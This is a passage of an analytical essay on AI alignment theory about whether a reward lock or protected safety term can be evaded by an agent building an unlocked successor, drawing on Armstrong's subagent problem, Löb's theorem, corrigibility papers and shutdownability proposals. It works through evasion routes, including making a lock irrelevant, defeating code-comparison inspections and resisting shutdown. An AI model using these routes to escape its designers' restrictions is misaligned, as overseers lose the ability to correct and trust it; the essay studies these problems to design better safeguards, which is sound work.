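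The maker can approve a successor with a weaker proof system, because a stronger system can sometimes prove a weaker one sound. But that successor can only approve one with an even weaker system. If the maker starts five levels above the weakest useful system, the chain of successors ends after five generations. Limits on memory and computing time don't remove the obstacle by themselves, since a version of Löb's theorem also holds for reasoners with limited resources.

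#### Later answers

Some answers still require proof. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) discusses two ways to construct an endless sequence of agents in which each can justify activating the next and none falls below a set level of reasoning power. It calls the constructions clever but notes their "nonstandard flavor". It proposes letting the second agent think but not act, so that the first agent judges particular conclusions instead of vouching for every conclusion the second might reach. For an agent that modifies itself, this could mean restricting which parts of its source code it may rewrite.

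A partial lock on an agent's code might make trust easier. But it doesn't help a maker evade a limit on its own power. If the subagent is only allowed to think, the maker has to carry out the plans itself and incurs the penalty for doing so.

Another approach changes the logic used to model agents. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once agents can form sentences that refer to themselves. Most models of agency in game theory, computer science and philosophy use one of these logics. The paper offers two replacements that avoid Löb's obstacle while keeping a defensible account of human-like knowledge and belief.

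An agent might also do without proof. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* describes a "heuristic estimator", which produces estimates that later arguments can overturn. If such an estimator trusts itself, learning that a good argument for a large value of X exists should raise its estimate of X even before it sees the argument. Löb's theorem does not seem to apply to this kind of trust, and the paper presents it as plausible that an estimator could trust itself this way.

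Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, take the probabilistic approach further. They credit Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. By their definition, one agent trusts another if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify the other. They then ask when an agent trusts its later self, using updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to in advance.

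The simplest version of the agent chooses a complete policy in a single calculation. Demski and colleagues prove that this agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, as long as its reward depends only on its behaviour and not on how it thinks. Any policy that includes self-modification has the same outward behaviour as some policy that doesn't, so it cannot score higher. But they find this result unsatisfying, because an agent that has already settled every future choice has no later decisions to trust.

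A more realistic version of the agent chooses one action at a time and can fail to coordinate with itself. In one example, an agent chooses between a red and a green button, forgets its choice, then chooses again. It receives $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other choice will be green with probability p, green is worth 10p and red is worth 5(1 − p), so it chooses red whenever p is below a third. The agent would gain from a modification that forced it to choose green.

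Demski and colleagues rule out such cases by assumption and then prove that the agent doesn't strictly prefer to modify itself, even though it can't predict its later actions. They call their results preliminary sketches and the restrictions severe. Each modification may change only one of the agent's responses. The agent must also estimate the value of its later choices as accurately as if it already knew them, which they compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. The theorems cover an agent that alters its own responses, which is simpler than releasing a separate machine.

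None of this would stop a maker that is willing to take risks. Fallenstein and Soares think it unlikely that real agents will base their behaviour entirely on proofs. In the teleporter world, building a subagent was worth 0.25 to the maker, compared with 0.015 for walking down the corridor. If a faulty subagent could do nothing worse than fail to press the button, the maker would do better to release any subagent with more than a 6% chance of working.

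## Which parts of the subagent argument apply to reward locks

In Armstrong's gridworlds, a robot builds a subagent to get around a limit on its own power. An agent with a locked reward component might build an unlocked successor for a similar reason, and the component would then not influence how the work gets done. Nobody appears to have published this argument in full, but two of Armstrong's earlier posts come close.

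### Earlier versions of the argument

Armstrong's *The subagent problem is really hard* (2015) treats subagents as a problem for many kinds of restriction. If designers tell an AI to achieve a goal within a fixed number of computer cycles, it can spend those cycles building a subagent with the same goal but no limit. The same trick gets around a limit on energy. If designers keep an AI in a box to answer questions, it can stay there while it plans an unboxed copy of itself.

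An older post, Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), is closer to a reward lock. A satisficer is an agent that aims only to bring its expected utility up to a target. If the target is nine paperclips, it can stop when it is 90% sure that it has made ten. A maximiser always takes the action with the highest expected utility, so it does at least as well by the same utility function. Armstrong concludes that becoming a maximiser is an easy way for a satisficer to reach its target if it can rewrite itself.

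A commenter gave an example in which a satisficer can reach its target only by becoming a maximiser. Sally, a satisficer with a target of nine paperclips, is on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, she is offered nine, but can turn them down to get ten. A satisficer would accept the nine, so Sally's expected utility is ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which is below her target. A maximiser would turn down the nine, for an expected utility of ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9. Sally therefore rewrites herself as a maximiser before the toss.

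Another commenter pointed out that a satisficer that could not modify its own code could build a maximiser instead. The argument about reward locks is nearly the same. The designers protect the restriction, but the agent leaves it in place and builds something without it. Sally, for instance, could send a maximiser to play in her place.

But limits on cycles, energy and effort restrict how an agent pursues its goal, while a locked component is part of the goal. An agent with a locked injury term has some reason to care about injuries, whereas Sally has no reason to care about remaining a satisficer.

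### The argument for reward locks

Adapted to a reward lock, the argument has four premises. The wording is a reconstruction from Armstrong's work:

1. The lock covers only the agent that carries it, so a machine built by that agent can lack the locked component.
2. By the rest of its goal, the agent would gain from something that the locked component discourages it from doing.
3. The component does not discourage building the other machine enough to cancel this gain.
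4. The agent can release the machine and rely on it to do the work.

If all four are true, the agent does better by building an unlocked successor than by doing the work itself or leaving it undone. The successor then does what the designers wanted to discourage, even though the lock has not failed.

#### A night's work

An invented example shows how much depends on the wording of the locked component. An agent receives a reward of 10 when a job gets done, whoever does it. Its locked component subtracts 1 for each hour that the agent itself works at night. The job takes eight hours of night work. Building a worker that lacks the component takes the agent three hours, also at night, and the worker then does the job in eight hours.

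| What the agent cares about | Score for doing the job itself | Score for building a worker | Score for doing neither | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The job and its own night hours | 10 − 8 = 2 | 10 − 3 = 7 | 0 | Build a worker |
| The job and everyone's night hours | 10 − 8 = 2 | 10 − 3 − 8 = −1 | 0 | Do the job itself |
| Only its own night hours | −8 | −3 | 0 | Do neither |

If the component counts only the agent's own hours, it registers three hours of night work, but the job leads to 11. An agent without the component would have done the job itself, which would have taken eight, so the component has increased the night work it was supposed to reduce.

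A component that counts everyone's hours doesn't rule out building a worker. If the worker could do the job in four hours, building it would score 10 − 3 − 4 = 3, and the agent would build it. But the total would then be seven hours, one fewer than if the agent did the job alone. Under this wording, the agent prefers to build a worker only when doing so reduces the total hours.

### Whether the lock covers only one agent

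The simplest lock write-protects part of one program's memory and has no effect on other programs, so the first premise is true by default. Designers can make it false. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* proposes hard-wiring five utility terms into an agent and having every agent it creates inherit them word for word. In the paper's model, creating an agent is an explicit action whose input is the new agent's source code, weights or prompt, so designers can attach conditions to that action.

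This makes the premise false for any agent created in the approved way. The warehouse program might instead write an ordinary control script and run it on another computer. If the system doesn't recognise this as creating an agent, the script inherits nothing.

### Whether the agent gains

An agent that cares only about the locked component has nothing to gain from the job, as the last row of the table shows. The argument applies only to an agent with a mixed goal, and the rest of that goal must reward results that other machines bring about. If the agent received the 10 only for jobs it did itself, building a worker would score −3. Evasion therefore depends on the reward counting everyone's work while the locked component counts only the agent's own.

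Designers could remove the mismatch by restricting the reward as well, but an agent that gets no reward for delegated work will not delegate even when people want it to. The agent might also get around the restriction. In the teleporter world, if only the agent's own presence at the button counted, a subagent could carry the agent there.

A commenter on *Satisficers want to become maximisers* raised an objection that bears on this premise. They argued that an agent will ignore anything outside its utility function if it can, so Armstrong had created the problem by leaving the satisficer's target out of it. If Sally's utility function rose to 9 and then stayed flat, she would be indifferent between remaining a satisficer and becoming a maximiser. If it instead gave 1 when the expected number of paperclips was between 8 and 11, and 0 otherwise, she would strictly prefer to remain as she is,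 because a maximiser would overshoot. Armstrong replied that these agents were maximisers with bounded utility functions, and that the disagreement was only about wording.

The objection has more force against the argument about locks, because a locked component is already inside the reward. The agent in the example aims to avoid working at night, but it still builds the worker because that aim covers only its own hours. The commenter's second utility function works because it depends on the number of paperclips, whoever makes them. Putting a restriction inside the reward therefore removes the motive for evasion only if the restriction is about results.

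The commenter's first utility function shows that even this may not be enough. An agent whose utility is flat above nine paperclips loses no utility if its successor makes a million, so it would build an unrestricted maximiser if that were slightly easier than building a restrained one. The component has to count the excess as a loss to give the agent a reason to avoid this.

### Whether the component discourages building enough

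Designers who saw the agent building workers might make the component stronger. If each hour of the agent's night work subtracted 2 instead of 1, doing the job itself would score 10 − 16 = −6 and building a worker would score 10 − 6 = 4. The stronger component would deter the agent from doing the job itself, but not from evading the component by building a worker. The agent stops building workers at night only when each hour subtracts more than 3.33, and by then it doesn't do the job at all.

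The agent could still build an unlocked worker during the day. The component doesn't penalize daytime building, so this scores 10 however heavily the component is weighted, even if it has absolute priority. *Core Safety Values* sets the weights far enough apart for each safety term to override the ordinary task reward. An agent that put avoiding its own night work above everything else would never work at night, so an unlocked worker would be its only way to get the job done.

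#### A charge for building

A separate penalty for building another agent would address the problem more directly. For one night's job, the penalty has to be more than 5, the difference between 7 and 2. But the agent builds the worker once and can use it every night. Over 30 nights, working alone scores 60, while building a worker on the first night scores 7 + 29 × 10 = 297, so the penalty would have to exceed 237. Designers who don't know how long the agent will run can't know how large to make the penalty.

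Designers would also have to specify what they are penalising. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes a general difficulty with penalising particular bad behaviours. If an AI's best option is X and designers add a penalty that covers X, the next-best option may be whatever is most similar to X without triggering the penalty.

Hudson suggests that, in the short term, designers could use training neural networks on incorrigible goals as an approximation of the set of agent-creating actions. By Arbital's reasoning, an agent penalized for training a network might instead give new instructions to a network that somebody else had trained, or pay or persuade a person to work at night. *The subagent problem is really hard* discusses whether "subagent" would cover a corporation, an employee, a thousand pieces of code on different computers,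 or even an idea that spreads through the human population.

Armstrong's best suggestion there was to define subagents as intelligences that can plan and react. They could be detected by the small effect of some large events. For example, a meteor heading for Earth should change the future a great deal, but a capable subagent would divert it. He recognized that a maker could get around this definition by programming its subagent not to react in whatever way the definition tested. The night worker would lose little from this restriction, because it can do its job without reacting to meteors.

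One commenter on the post thought it would be easier to ban only the creation of other superintelligences. Armstrong asked how this could be done, and said he could imagine physical restrictions more easily than motivational ones. Even a successful ban would do little to protect many reward locks. A subagent that escapes a limit on power is dangerous because it becomes powerful, but a machine needs very little intelligence to move pallets at night or drive a forklift carelessly.

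#### Leaving it to the main goal

*Simplifying Corrigibility* (2024) objects to giving a protected component this task at all. It defines corrigibility narrowly, as not resisting modification. It agrees that a corrigible AI that built an incorrigible one would be disastrous, as would a corrigible AI that started a nuclear war or removed the oxygen from the atmosphere. It classes all three as failures of "safe exploration" rather than corrigibility, and proposes to prevent them by changing the AI's main goal to favour low-impact, reversible outcomes.

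On this view, the night-work component doesn't need to mention successors. The rest of the agent's goal should make every harmful act unattractive, including releasing a harmful machine. This would be a good answer if designers could write such a goal, but the post says that nobody has a solution ready. If designers used an agent-relative impact penalty, Armstrong's loophole would return. The approach also moves the protection into the unlocked part of the goal, and designers who lock one component presumably have some doubt that the rest will stay as they wrote it.

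A goal that ranks only final outcomes could also miss a temporary successor. One commenter asked how to tell from the state of the universe in 100 years whether someone was manipulated in 2032. The post's author answered that low-impact methods, if researchers can develop them, would be a way to avoid manipulation in the short term. A worker that dismantles itself every morning raises the same difficulty, because its night work doesn't count if the goal scores only what is left at the end.

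### Whether the agent can release the successor and rely on it

A commenter on *The subagent problem is really hard* argued that a mind can be very powerful and still be unable to make subagents that share its goals, and cited humans as proof. Armstrong replied that people would be much better at making such subagents if they could copy their brains and modify the copies.

Another commenter suggested keeping an AI away from its own source code, perhaps by running it on specialised hardware. This kind of lock would make copying harder. Armstrong accepted that this was possible but saw it as one more thing that could fail. The AI might learn about itself by watching how people run it, and a world that has built one AI will have plenty of tools for building others. The subagent also doesn't have to be a copy of the AI, because it only has to do one job.

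Trust is also a smaller obstacle here than in Armstrong's example, where the agent that built the subagent had to give up some control to avoid the penalty. A component that counts the agent's own night hours doesn't measure what the agent could order its worker to do, so the agent can supervise the worker all night, correct its mistakes and switch it off in the morning.

Holtman argues that advanced agents will usually want to keep control of their subagents. This is no obstacle here either, because an agent that wants control would simply have reason to build an unlocked worker that takes orders.

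Designers could change the component so that work the agent orders counts as its own. Building a supervised worker would then score 10 − 3 − 8 = −1, and the agent could reach 7 only by letting the worker run independently. This restores both Naiff and Goel's condition that the maker must not control a subagent when it begins to act and the problem of trusting the subagent. If the independent worker does the job with probability p, building it scores 10p − 3, which is better than working alone only if p is above 0.5.

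### Comparing the two cases

The premises leave out some features of Armstrong's constructions that have no obvious equivalent in a reward lock.

| Feature | In Armstrong's argument | With a reward lock |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The penalty measures one agent's abilities | The same gap exists if the component is about one agent's actions or states |
| Control | The maker has to give up some control when gains are penalised | Only necessary if the component counts what the agent orders or could order |
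| Self-restriction | An agent can evade the penalty by limiting its own options | Only useful if the component scores abilities or dispositions |
| Doing nothing | Cancels the penalty under the stepwise baseline | Usually has no such effect |
| Floors and ceilings | A subagent defeats ceilings on ability but not floors | The proof does not cover floors on concern or motivation |

All of these features carry over if the locked component is an agent-relative impact penalty. The lock then keeps the penalty's formula unchanged, so the loophole remains.

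#### Limiting one's own options

In the button world, a robot that made itself unable to turn could walk past the red button without penalty, because the penalty measured what the robot could do. The night-work component measures what the agent does, so the agent gains nothing by making itself unable to work at night, since it can avoid the subtraction by not working then.

Some components would score abilities or dispositions. Suppose a warehouse program receives a bonus as long as it would stop its forklifts if a worker shouted. Designers might prefer this to a penalty for injuries, because they could check whether the program is safe before an accident happens. The program could keep one parked forklift that it would certainly stop, and hand the others to a controller that ignores shouting. It would still have the right disposition and receive the full bonus, but the disposition would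 no longer protect anyone in the warehouse. Similarly, Armstrong's subagent was committed to obeying orders that its maker would never give.

#### Doing nothing

The stepwise inaction baseline compares each action with doing nothing, so Armstrong's maker avoids any further penalty by standing still after it releases the subagent. Most reward components don't make this comparison. For example, if the night-work component counts everyone's hours, it subtracts 8 for the worker's shift whether the agent is busy or idle.

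A component about *causing* harm could bring the baseline back. Suppose the injury term counts only injuries that would not have happened if the program had skipped its latest action. The program releases a careless controller, then does nothing for a week while the controller injures three people. Skipping its latest action would have prevented none of the injuries, so the term counts none of them. It would count all three if the baseline were instead that the program had never acted.

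The AUP term in *Core Safety Values* lies somewhere between the two cases. Its penalty is

(1/k) Σᵢ |E_b[uᵢ(S)] − E_b′[uᵢ(S)]|

Here b is the agent's belief about the world state S before its move, and b′ is its prediction of the state afterwards. Each of the k auxiliary functions uᵢ scores a state between 0 and 1. The formula does not take a maximum over the agent's policies, so it is agent-relative only if the designer picks functions that measure an ability.

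Its version of doing nothing also differs from AUP's. It leaves the world exactly as it was, so the formula compares the predicted state with the present one. Suppose there is one auxiliary function, and a subagent is about to lower that function's score from 0.8 to 0.3 while the maker waits. If the maker predicts this, it gets a penalty of 0.5 even though it is only waiting. The drawback is that the maker may have a reason to prevent changes that neither agent caused, as with the sushi dish on the conveyor belt.

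#### Floors and ceilings

Armstrong proved that a subagent can defeat a ceiling on ability but not a floor, because a pair of agents can do at least as much as one of them. Concern for others doesn't combine in this way. Suppose designers lock in a floor that makes a program always treat an injury as at least ten times as bad as a late order. The program then builds a controller that gives injuries no weight. It isn't clear what the pair's concern would be. The higher of the two weights is 10 and the average is 5, but if the controller drives every forklift, the weight that matters for safety is 0. The original program still satisfies its floor, but that doesn't guarantee any level of concern in the pair.

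A ceiling on motivation is no safer. A satisficer's target, for example, limits how hard the agent tries, but the satisficer could get around it by building a maximiser. So Armstrong's asymmetry applies to locked components that measure ability, but designers can't rely on it for components that measure how much an agent cares or how hard it tries. If the component describes the state of the world, the number of agents doesn't matter, and both floors and ceilings apply to whatever the agent and its subagent bring about together.

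### Breaking a lock and making it irrelevant

An agent breaks a lock if it alters the component that the lock protects. It makes the lock irrelevant if the component is unchanged but no longer affects what happens. The night-work agent makes its lock irrelevant, because its component still subtracts 1 for each hour the agent works, but a machine without that component now does the work.

Better security helps only against breaking the lock. Holtman describes a stop button that works through a stream of messages from an operations centre. Each message gives the agent permission to keep its normal reward function and is signed with a secret key. To disable the button, the agent would have to crack the encryption or steal the key from the centre, and designers can make both very difficult. An agent that builds an unlocked worker needs neither the key nor the messages. If stealing the key would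 take 50 units of the agent's resources and building the worker takes 3, doubling the first figure doesn't make the worker any harder to build.

A rule against self-modification would not cover building a worker either, because the agent that builds one has not modified itself. Everitt and colleagues considered writing such a rule into the utility function as a punishment. They decided that a realistic agent would not need it, and that it might be hard to permit only useful rewrites.

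Removing the ability to tamper also doesn't remove an agent's other bad incentives. *Core Safety Values* proves that no single reward function can make an agent meet all five desiderata for corrigibility across a class of environments that contain an off switch, a way to rewire the reward, and catastrophes that the reward function scores as good. The agent rewires its reward because the new reward is more than twice as high as any genuine one, but it resists shutdown because it expects more reward if it keeps running. A perfect lock would prevent the rewiring but not the resistance to shutdown.

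#### Changing the rest of the goal

If the lock leaves the rest of an agent's goal open to change, the agent could also make the locked component irrelevant without a second machine. Everitt and colleagues note that, in a model without self-modification, any policy is optimal for some utility function, such as one that gives full utility whenever the latest action follows that policy.

The same device can outweigh a locked term. Suppose the locked term can subtract at most m per step, and the rest of the reward adds a bonus of more than m/(1 − γ) for each action that follows a chosen policy. The agent can then never gain by departing from the policy to satisfy the locked term. With m at 1 and γ at 0.9, a bonus of just over 10 is enough. The locked term is unchanged but no longer affects any choice. To prevent this, designers would have to lock the term's weight relative to the rest of the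 reward as well as the term itself.

A realistic agent would usually not want to change its goal like this. A hedonistic agent might change the unlocked part, but this could have the opposite effect. If it replaced that part with a constant, only the locked term would still vary with its actions. The warehouse program would then try only to prevent injuries, and would probably stop shipping orders.

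#### What an inspection would find

Designers can detect a broken lock by keeping a copy of the injury term's code and comparing it each night with the code in the component. Any difference shows that something has changed the code. This check doesn't detect a lock that has become irrelevant, because the code still matches the copy.

The component's output can be even more misleading. Over 30 nights, an agent that did the job itself would have 240 subtracted for night work. An agent that built a worker would have 3 subtracted on the first night and nothing afterwards. Designers who checked only this record would think that the agent had almost stopped working at night. To find out what had happened, they would need a separate count of the total hours worked by all machines, which would be 11 on the first night and eight on each later night.

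## Reward locks that also cover successors

An agent with a locked component builds an unlocked successor when the gain on the rest of its goal, g, exceeds what it gives up to build the successor, c, plus the resulting loss on its own locked component, ℓ. Designers can raise c by penalising the agent for building such successors or by making their parts more expensive. They can raise ℓ by defining the component so that it counts what successors do. They can also require every successor to carry the lock, so that the agent has no unlocked one to choose. Only raising ℓ makes the harm count against the agent's plan. Penalties, prices and inheritance rules do not change g, so the agent still has a reason to look for a way around them.

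### Penalties for building unlocked agents

Soares and colleagues considered adding penalties to an agent's utility function for deceiving its programmers, blocking access to the shutdown button and building agents without buttons. They thought this approach generally unsatisfactory. If the programmers give the agent the wrong goal by mistake, it still gains if they believe it has the right one. A penalty for deception therefore gives it a reason to search for ways to influence their beliefs that the definition of deception doesn't cover.

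They considered the search dangerous even if it was likely to fail, because it would harm the programmers if it succeeded. They compared the penalty to taking a toaster that burns bread and adding a cooling element to work against the heating coil. A better design would give the agent no reason to search.

Hudson points out that an agent would give up reward to avoid such a penalty on a technicality, up to the amount it would lose by obeying the rule. In the night-work example, building an unlocked worker leaves the agent 237 better off over 30 nights than working alone. A penalty of 240 deters it from building anything the definition covers. But a worker just outside the definition is still worth 237, so even a search with a 5% chance of finding one is worth about 12. Raising the penalty to 2,000 wouldn't change either figure.

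A defender of penalties could reply that Soares and colleagues had no design that both removed the motive and met their other requirements. Until someone finds one, a penalty with a broad definition at least makes the search less likely to succeed. If the chance of success fell from 5% to 1%, the search would be worth only 2.4. But this protection weakens as the agent gets better at searching, and the motive remains.

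#### Shrinking the motive first

Hudson's method for goals that accept updates first removes much of what an agent would gain by creating other agents that resist updates, and then also penalises it for creating them. Hudson gives two reasons why an agent that accepts updates might create one that doesn't. The resistant agent may take less computation to train, and it may be more useful to its maker because nobody can change its goal.

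To remove the second reason, Hudson gives the maker a veto over updates to all its descendants. The maker's reward is calculated as if it had used the veto, with a small bonus for not using it. An updatable descendant is then worth as much to the maker as it would be if nobody ever updated it.

For example, suppose a worker is worth 100 to its maker, but there is a 20% chance that people will update it and lower this value by 60, so its expected value is 88. If an updatable worker takes 3 more units to train, the maker gets 85 from it and 100 from a resistant one, a difference of 15. With the veto, the updatable worker is worth 97 and the difference is 3. A penalty slightly above 3 is then enough, and the maker would spend at most 3 on evading it.

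Hudson proves that the resulting goal is recursively corrigible if designers know which actions create agents without such goals. One drawback of the veto is that an update to a descendant needs approval from that descendant and all its predecessors. If ten agents in a chain each approve independently with 99% probability, the update goes through only about 90% of the time. Hudson also thinks the infrastructure for such vetoes may be hard to build. The two gridworld experiments test whether an agent accepts shutdown and a change of goal, but the agent can't build another agent in either one.

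The method is harder to apply to an injury term because that term is supposed to affect a worker's job every day, whereas a veto over updates doesn't affect the job until somebody sends an update. Rewarding the maker as if its successor could ignore the injury term would reward the careless work that the term is meant to prevent.

### Components about the state of the world

If a component counts every injury in the warehouse, designers don't need to know which machine caused an injury or who built the machine. Soares and colleagues took a similar approach to shutdown. They wrote that once an agent can build others, its shutdown utility must depend both on whether the original hardware stops and on the agent's earlier actions, such as building a successor that nobody can shut down.

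This remedy removes the motive for evasion to the extent that the component describes the harm correctly, because the agent then gains nothing by finding an unusual way to build a careless successor.

The drawback is that the component also counts what other people do. Suppose it subtracts 1 from the agent's reward for every hour that anyone works at night, and a neighbour plans to work for six hours. If jamming the neighbour's door lowers the reward by 1, the agent still gains 5 overall. The forum commenter who considered removing AUP's comparison with doing nothing worried about this kind of interference. Turner replied that the change would stop people from pursuing an auxiliary goal if the agent could observe the whole world, but that it seemed a decent idea if the agent could observe only part of it.

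A baseline reduces the problem. If the component counts only night work beyond what would have happened if the agent had never acted, the neighbour's six hours don't count, and the agent gains nothing by jamming the door. But if the agent also runs a worker for eight hours, jamming the door reduces the excess from eight hours to two. To prevent this, designers could count each person's and each machine's hours separately and penalise decreases as well as increases. Jamming the door would then raise the penalty from 8 to 14. The agent would also be penalised for helping the neighbour finish early, even though nobody would mind that help.

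The choice of baseline can also reopen Armstrong's loophole. In the July 2025 version of *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, a maker that waits while its subagent lowers an auxiliary score incurs an AUP penalty. In the February 2026 version, the penalty instead measures the difference between the predicted state of the world and what would happen if the agent did nothing for one step, so the penalty for waiting is 0. This removes the agent's reason to interfere with changes it didn't cause, but it also lets a maker stand by without penalty while its subagent acts.

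Some components change meaning when designers reword them in this way. A rule that an agent must not lie differs from a goal of minimising the number of lies in the world, because an agent with that goal would tell one lie to prevent two. Designers who want each machine to be honest need to give each one its own rule against lying.

### Inheritance

The inherited safety terms in *Core Safety Values* belong to a model of a game between an assistant and a person who has an off switch. In each round, the assistant can propose an action and wait for approval, disable the switch and act at once, or shut itself down. It can also send the person messages. Five separate terms score the round, in order of priority:

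| Term | What it scores |
|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting without it or shutting down unasked |
| Switch access | A penalty for changing the probability that the off switch works |
| Truthfulness | +1 if every message is true, −1 otherwise |
| Low impact | A penalty of up to 1 for changes in the auxiliary scores |
| Task | Ordinary usefulness, between −B and B |

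The total is a weighted sum. Suppose its weights α₁ to α₅ are 20, 17, 11, 10 and 0.01, and B is 1. An assistant that waits for approval but lies, has the greatest possible impact and fails completely at its task scores 20 − 11 − 10 − 0.01 = −1.01. An assistant that acts without approval scores at most −20 + 11 + 0.01 = −8.99, even if everything else goes perfectly. The difference of 7.98 is the safety margin for deference. The corresponding margins for truthfulness and low impact are 11.98 and 9.98.

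Deference means that the assistant also needs a person's approval before it creates another agent. This protects people only if that person checks the proposals. In one of the paper's examples, the person approves everything, so a fully corrigible assistant carries out an action with a utility of −2, although shutting down would have given −1.

#### The theorem for agents that create others

Over several rounds, an agent might break a rule now to gain more later. The paper's third theorem deals with this case, but it assumes that creating an agent copies the five terms into the new agent. It doesn't show that an agent would choose to pass the terms on.

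The theorem also requires each safety margin to be larger than

2γM/(1 − γ)

where M is the largest possible score in one round. This is the most that later rounds could add to the value of breaking a rule now. With the weights above, M is 58.01. If γ is 0.05, the margins have to be larger than 6.11, and they are. If γ is 0.9, they would have to be larger than 1,044.

Choosing different weights helps very little, because the requirement still fails for every γ of 0.1 or more. An agent with a γ of 0.1 discounts a reward two steps away to a hundredth of its value, so it can hardly plan ahead. According to the appendix to the July 2025 version, suitable weights exist if γ is below a third, or below a lower figure for some low-impact terms. But the margin for low impact is at most α₄, while M includes four weights that total more than 4.5 times α₄. Clipping the rewards, which is the appendix's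 proposal for a larger γ, would also shrink the margins if it shrank all five terms equally.

If the requirement holds, the theorem limits the probability that the agent acts without approval, lies or has an avoidable impact at any time in T rounds. This probability is at most

(ε_ctrl + 4ε_model/(1 − γ)) × C × (1 + 1/γ + … + 1/γᵀ⁻¹)

Here ε_model is the largest error in the learned reward for a round, and ε_ctrl is how far the agent's plan falls short of the best one. C is the sum of 1/(margin − minimum) over all the margins, and is 0.96 in the example.

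Suppose the expression in the first brackets is 0.001, which is very small compared with the maximum score of 58 per round. With γ at 0.05, the limit is about 0.1% for one round, 2% for two and 40% for three. For four rounds it is above 100%, so it rules nothing out. The limit grows quickly because a late mistake hardly lowers the discounted total, so an agent whose plan is nearly optimal overall could still behave badly in later rounds.

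The theorem also covers a gradual loss of human control, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. Even if the agent commits none of the listed violations, the theorem guarantees only that the probability of the loss passing 0.5 within 25 rounds is at most 99.5%.

#### What inheritance leaves open

Copying a component into every successor may not be enough if the component counts only the actions of the machine that has it. The night worker could inherit both its maker's reward of 10 for the job and the penalty of 1 for each hour of its own night work. If it has no time to build another worker, it does the job itself and scores 10 − 8 = 2. The maker again scores 7 for building it, and the two again work for 11 hours in total, so the lock has not reduced the night work even though it is intact in both machines.

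If a heavier component subtracted 2 for each hour, the worker would score −6 for doing the job and would refuse, so the maker would have no reason to build it. A fixed limit for each agent is less reliable. If each agent may work at most four hours a night, two obedient workers can share an eight-hour job, and each extra worker adds four more hours. To limit the total, the machines would need a shared count of hours as well as an inherited rule.

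Inheritance also leaves the maker with a motive to build something the system doesn't recognise as an agent. *Core Safety Values* suggests an auxiliary score that falls if the assistant's own terms or weights change, but this score doesn't cover a separate machine's terms.

#### Checking a modified agent

*Core Safety Values* proves that no computer program can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever break the rules. Designers therefore can't replace inheritance with a perfect test of each new machine. The proof in the July 2025 version takes an arbitrary program P and describes an agent that breaks a rule if P eventually stops running, and otherwise does nothing. A perfect checker could work out whether P ever stops by inspecting this agent. No program can do that for every P, a result known as the undecidability of the halting problem, so there is no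 perfect checker.

The paper uses this result to argue for building inheritance into the act of creating an agent. If an attacker later overwrites the inherited terms, no general test can show that the altered agent is safe. A further result extends this limit to checkers that use the conclusions of existing oversight methods, such as debates between AI systems.

The proof concerns arbitrary agents, which designers may not need to allow. They could prohibit any successor whose program they can't verify. A forklift controller that follows one of ten fixed routes, for example, might be easy to verify. The paper mentions restricting the class of agents but says such restrictions are rare in real systems. It instead accepts statistical guarantees and adds further layers of protection.

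The paper limits the check to whether the agent can break a rule within a finite number of steps, H. It states that a randomised procedure can answer this in time that grows only polynomially with the length of the agent's and environment's description. A developer could also prove the answer to an inspector without revealing the model's weights or its users' data.

A successor could pass this check and break a rule on step H + 1, much as Armstrong's subagent waited out a single-step penalty. Rare failures are also hard to find by testing. If a machine breaks a rule in one run out of a million, 1,000 test runs have a 0.1% chance of finding the fault. The paper's definition of safety requires the probability of breaking a rule within H steps to be exactly zero, which test runs alone can't establish.

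### Making locked parts the cheap default

Holtman suggests that society make parts with built-in stop functions cheaper than other parts. This suits an agent that is indifferent to whether its successors obey. In the construction example, such an agent preferred disobedient machinery by 100 to 99 because obedient machinery took an extra hour to program. If a ready-made controller with a stop function saved two hours, the figure for obedient machinery would rise to 101. The theorem by Soares and colleagues implies that the agent would then choose obedient machinery, since it chooses whichever kind has even the smallest advantage.

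The price difference must be larger if the agent gains from leaving the component out. If a locked worker would refuse to work at night, an unlocked one is still worth 237 to its maker over 30 nights, so unlocked parts would have to cost at least 237 more. The agent could also buy the cheap locked part and remove the lock. If removal takes 3 units of work, raising the price difference above 3 has no further effect. Low prices for locked parts therefore only work if the locks are hard to remove, and even then the agent might use an ordinary computer as an unlocked part.

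Holtman treats such measures as an extra layer of safety on top of agents' own incentive to control their subagents. A default that the agent loses nothing by following is useful in this role because it creates no new incentive to search for exceptions, though it doesn't remove any incentive the agent already had.

#### Copies as the default

An agent that can copy itself can already create successors easily. Elliott Thornley's proposal for shutdownable agents relies partly on this. Hudson describes the proposal as making agents choose as though they couldn't affect how long they will keep running. They can prefer one outcome to another if both involve the same running time, but not if the running times differ. Such an agent wouldn't spend resources to delay its own shutdown.

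Thornley recognises that the agent might create other agents that resist shutdown, but thinks this would be relatively easy to guard against. An exact copy would take little effort to make but would have the same indifference. To make a capable agent without that indifference, the agent would probably have to set up a training process. It would then have to work out how to make the new agent do what it wants, and people could watch for training more easily than for every possible form of resistance.

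This argument works best for successors as capable as their maker. A simple control program needs no training and may have no goals. The agent may also have a reason to leave such a program behind. Suppose it wants as many paperclips as possible, including any that other machines make after its shutdown. However long it runs, it would prefer to have built a machine that keeps making paperclips afterwards. Building the machine doesn't delay the agent's shutdown, so indifference to running time doesn't discourage the agent from building it.

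Hudson also objects that very unlikely events could dominate the agent's decisions. An agent that ignores how likely different running times are might give great weight to a plan that pays off only after ten years, even if people will almost certainly shut the agent down this week. Hudson warns that this could make the agent much less useful or lead it to resist correction after all.
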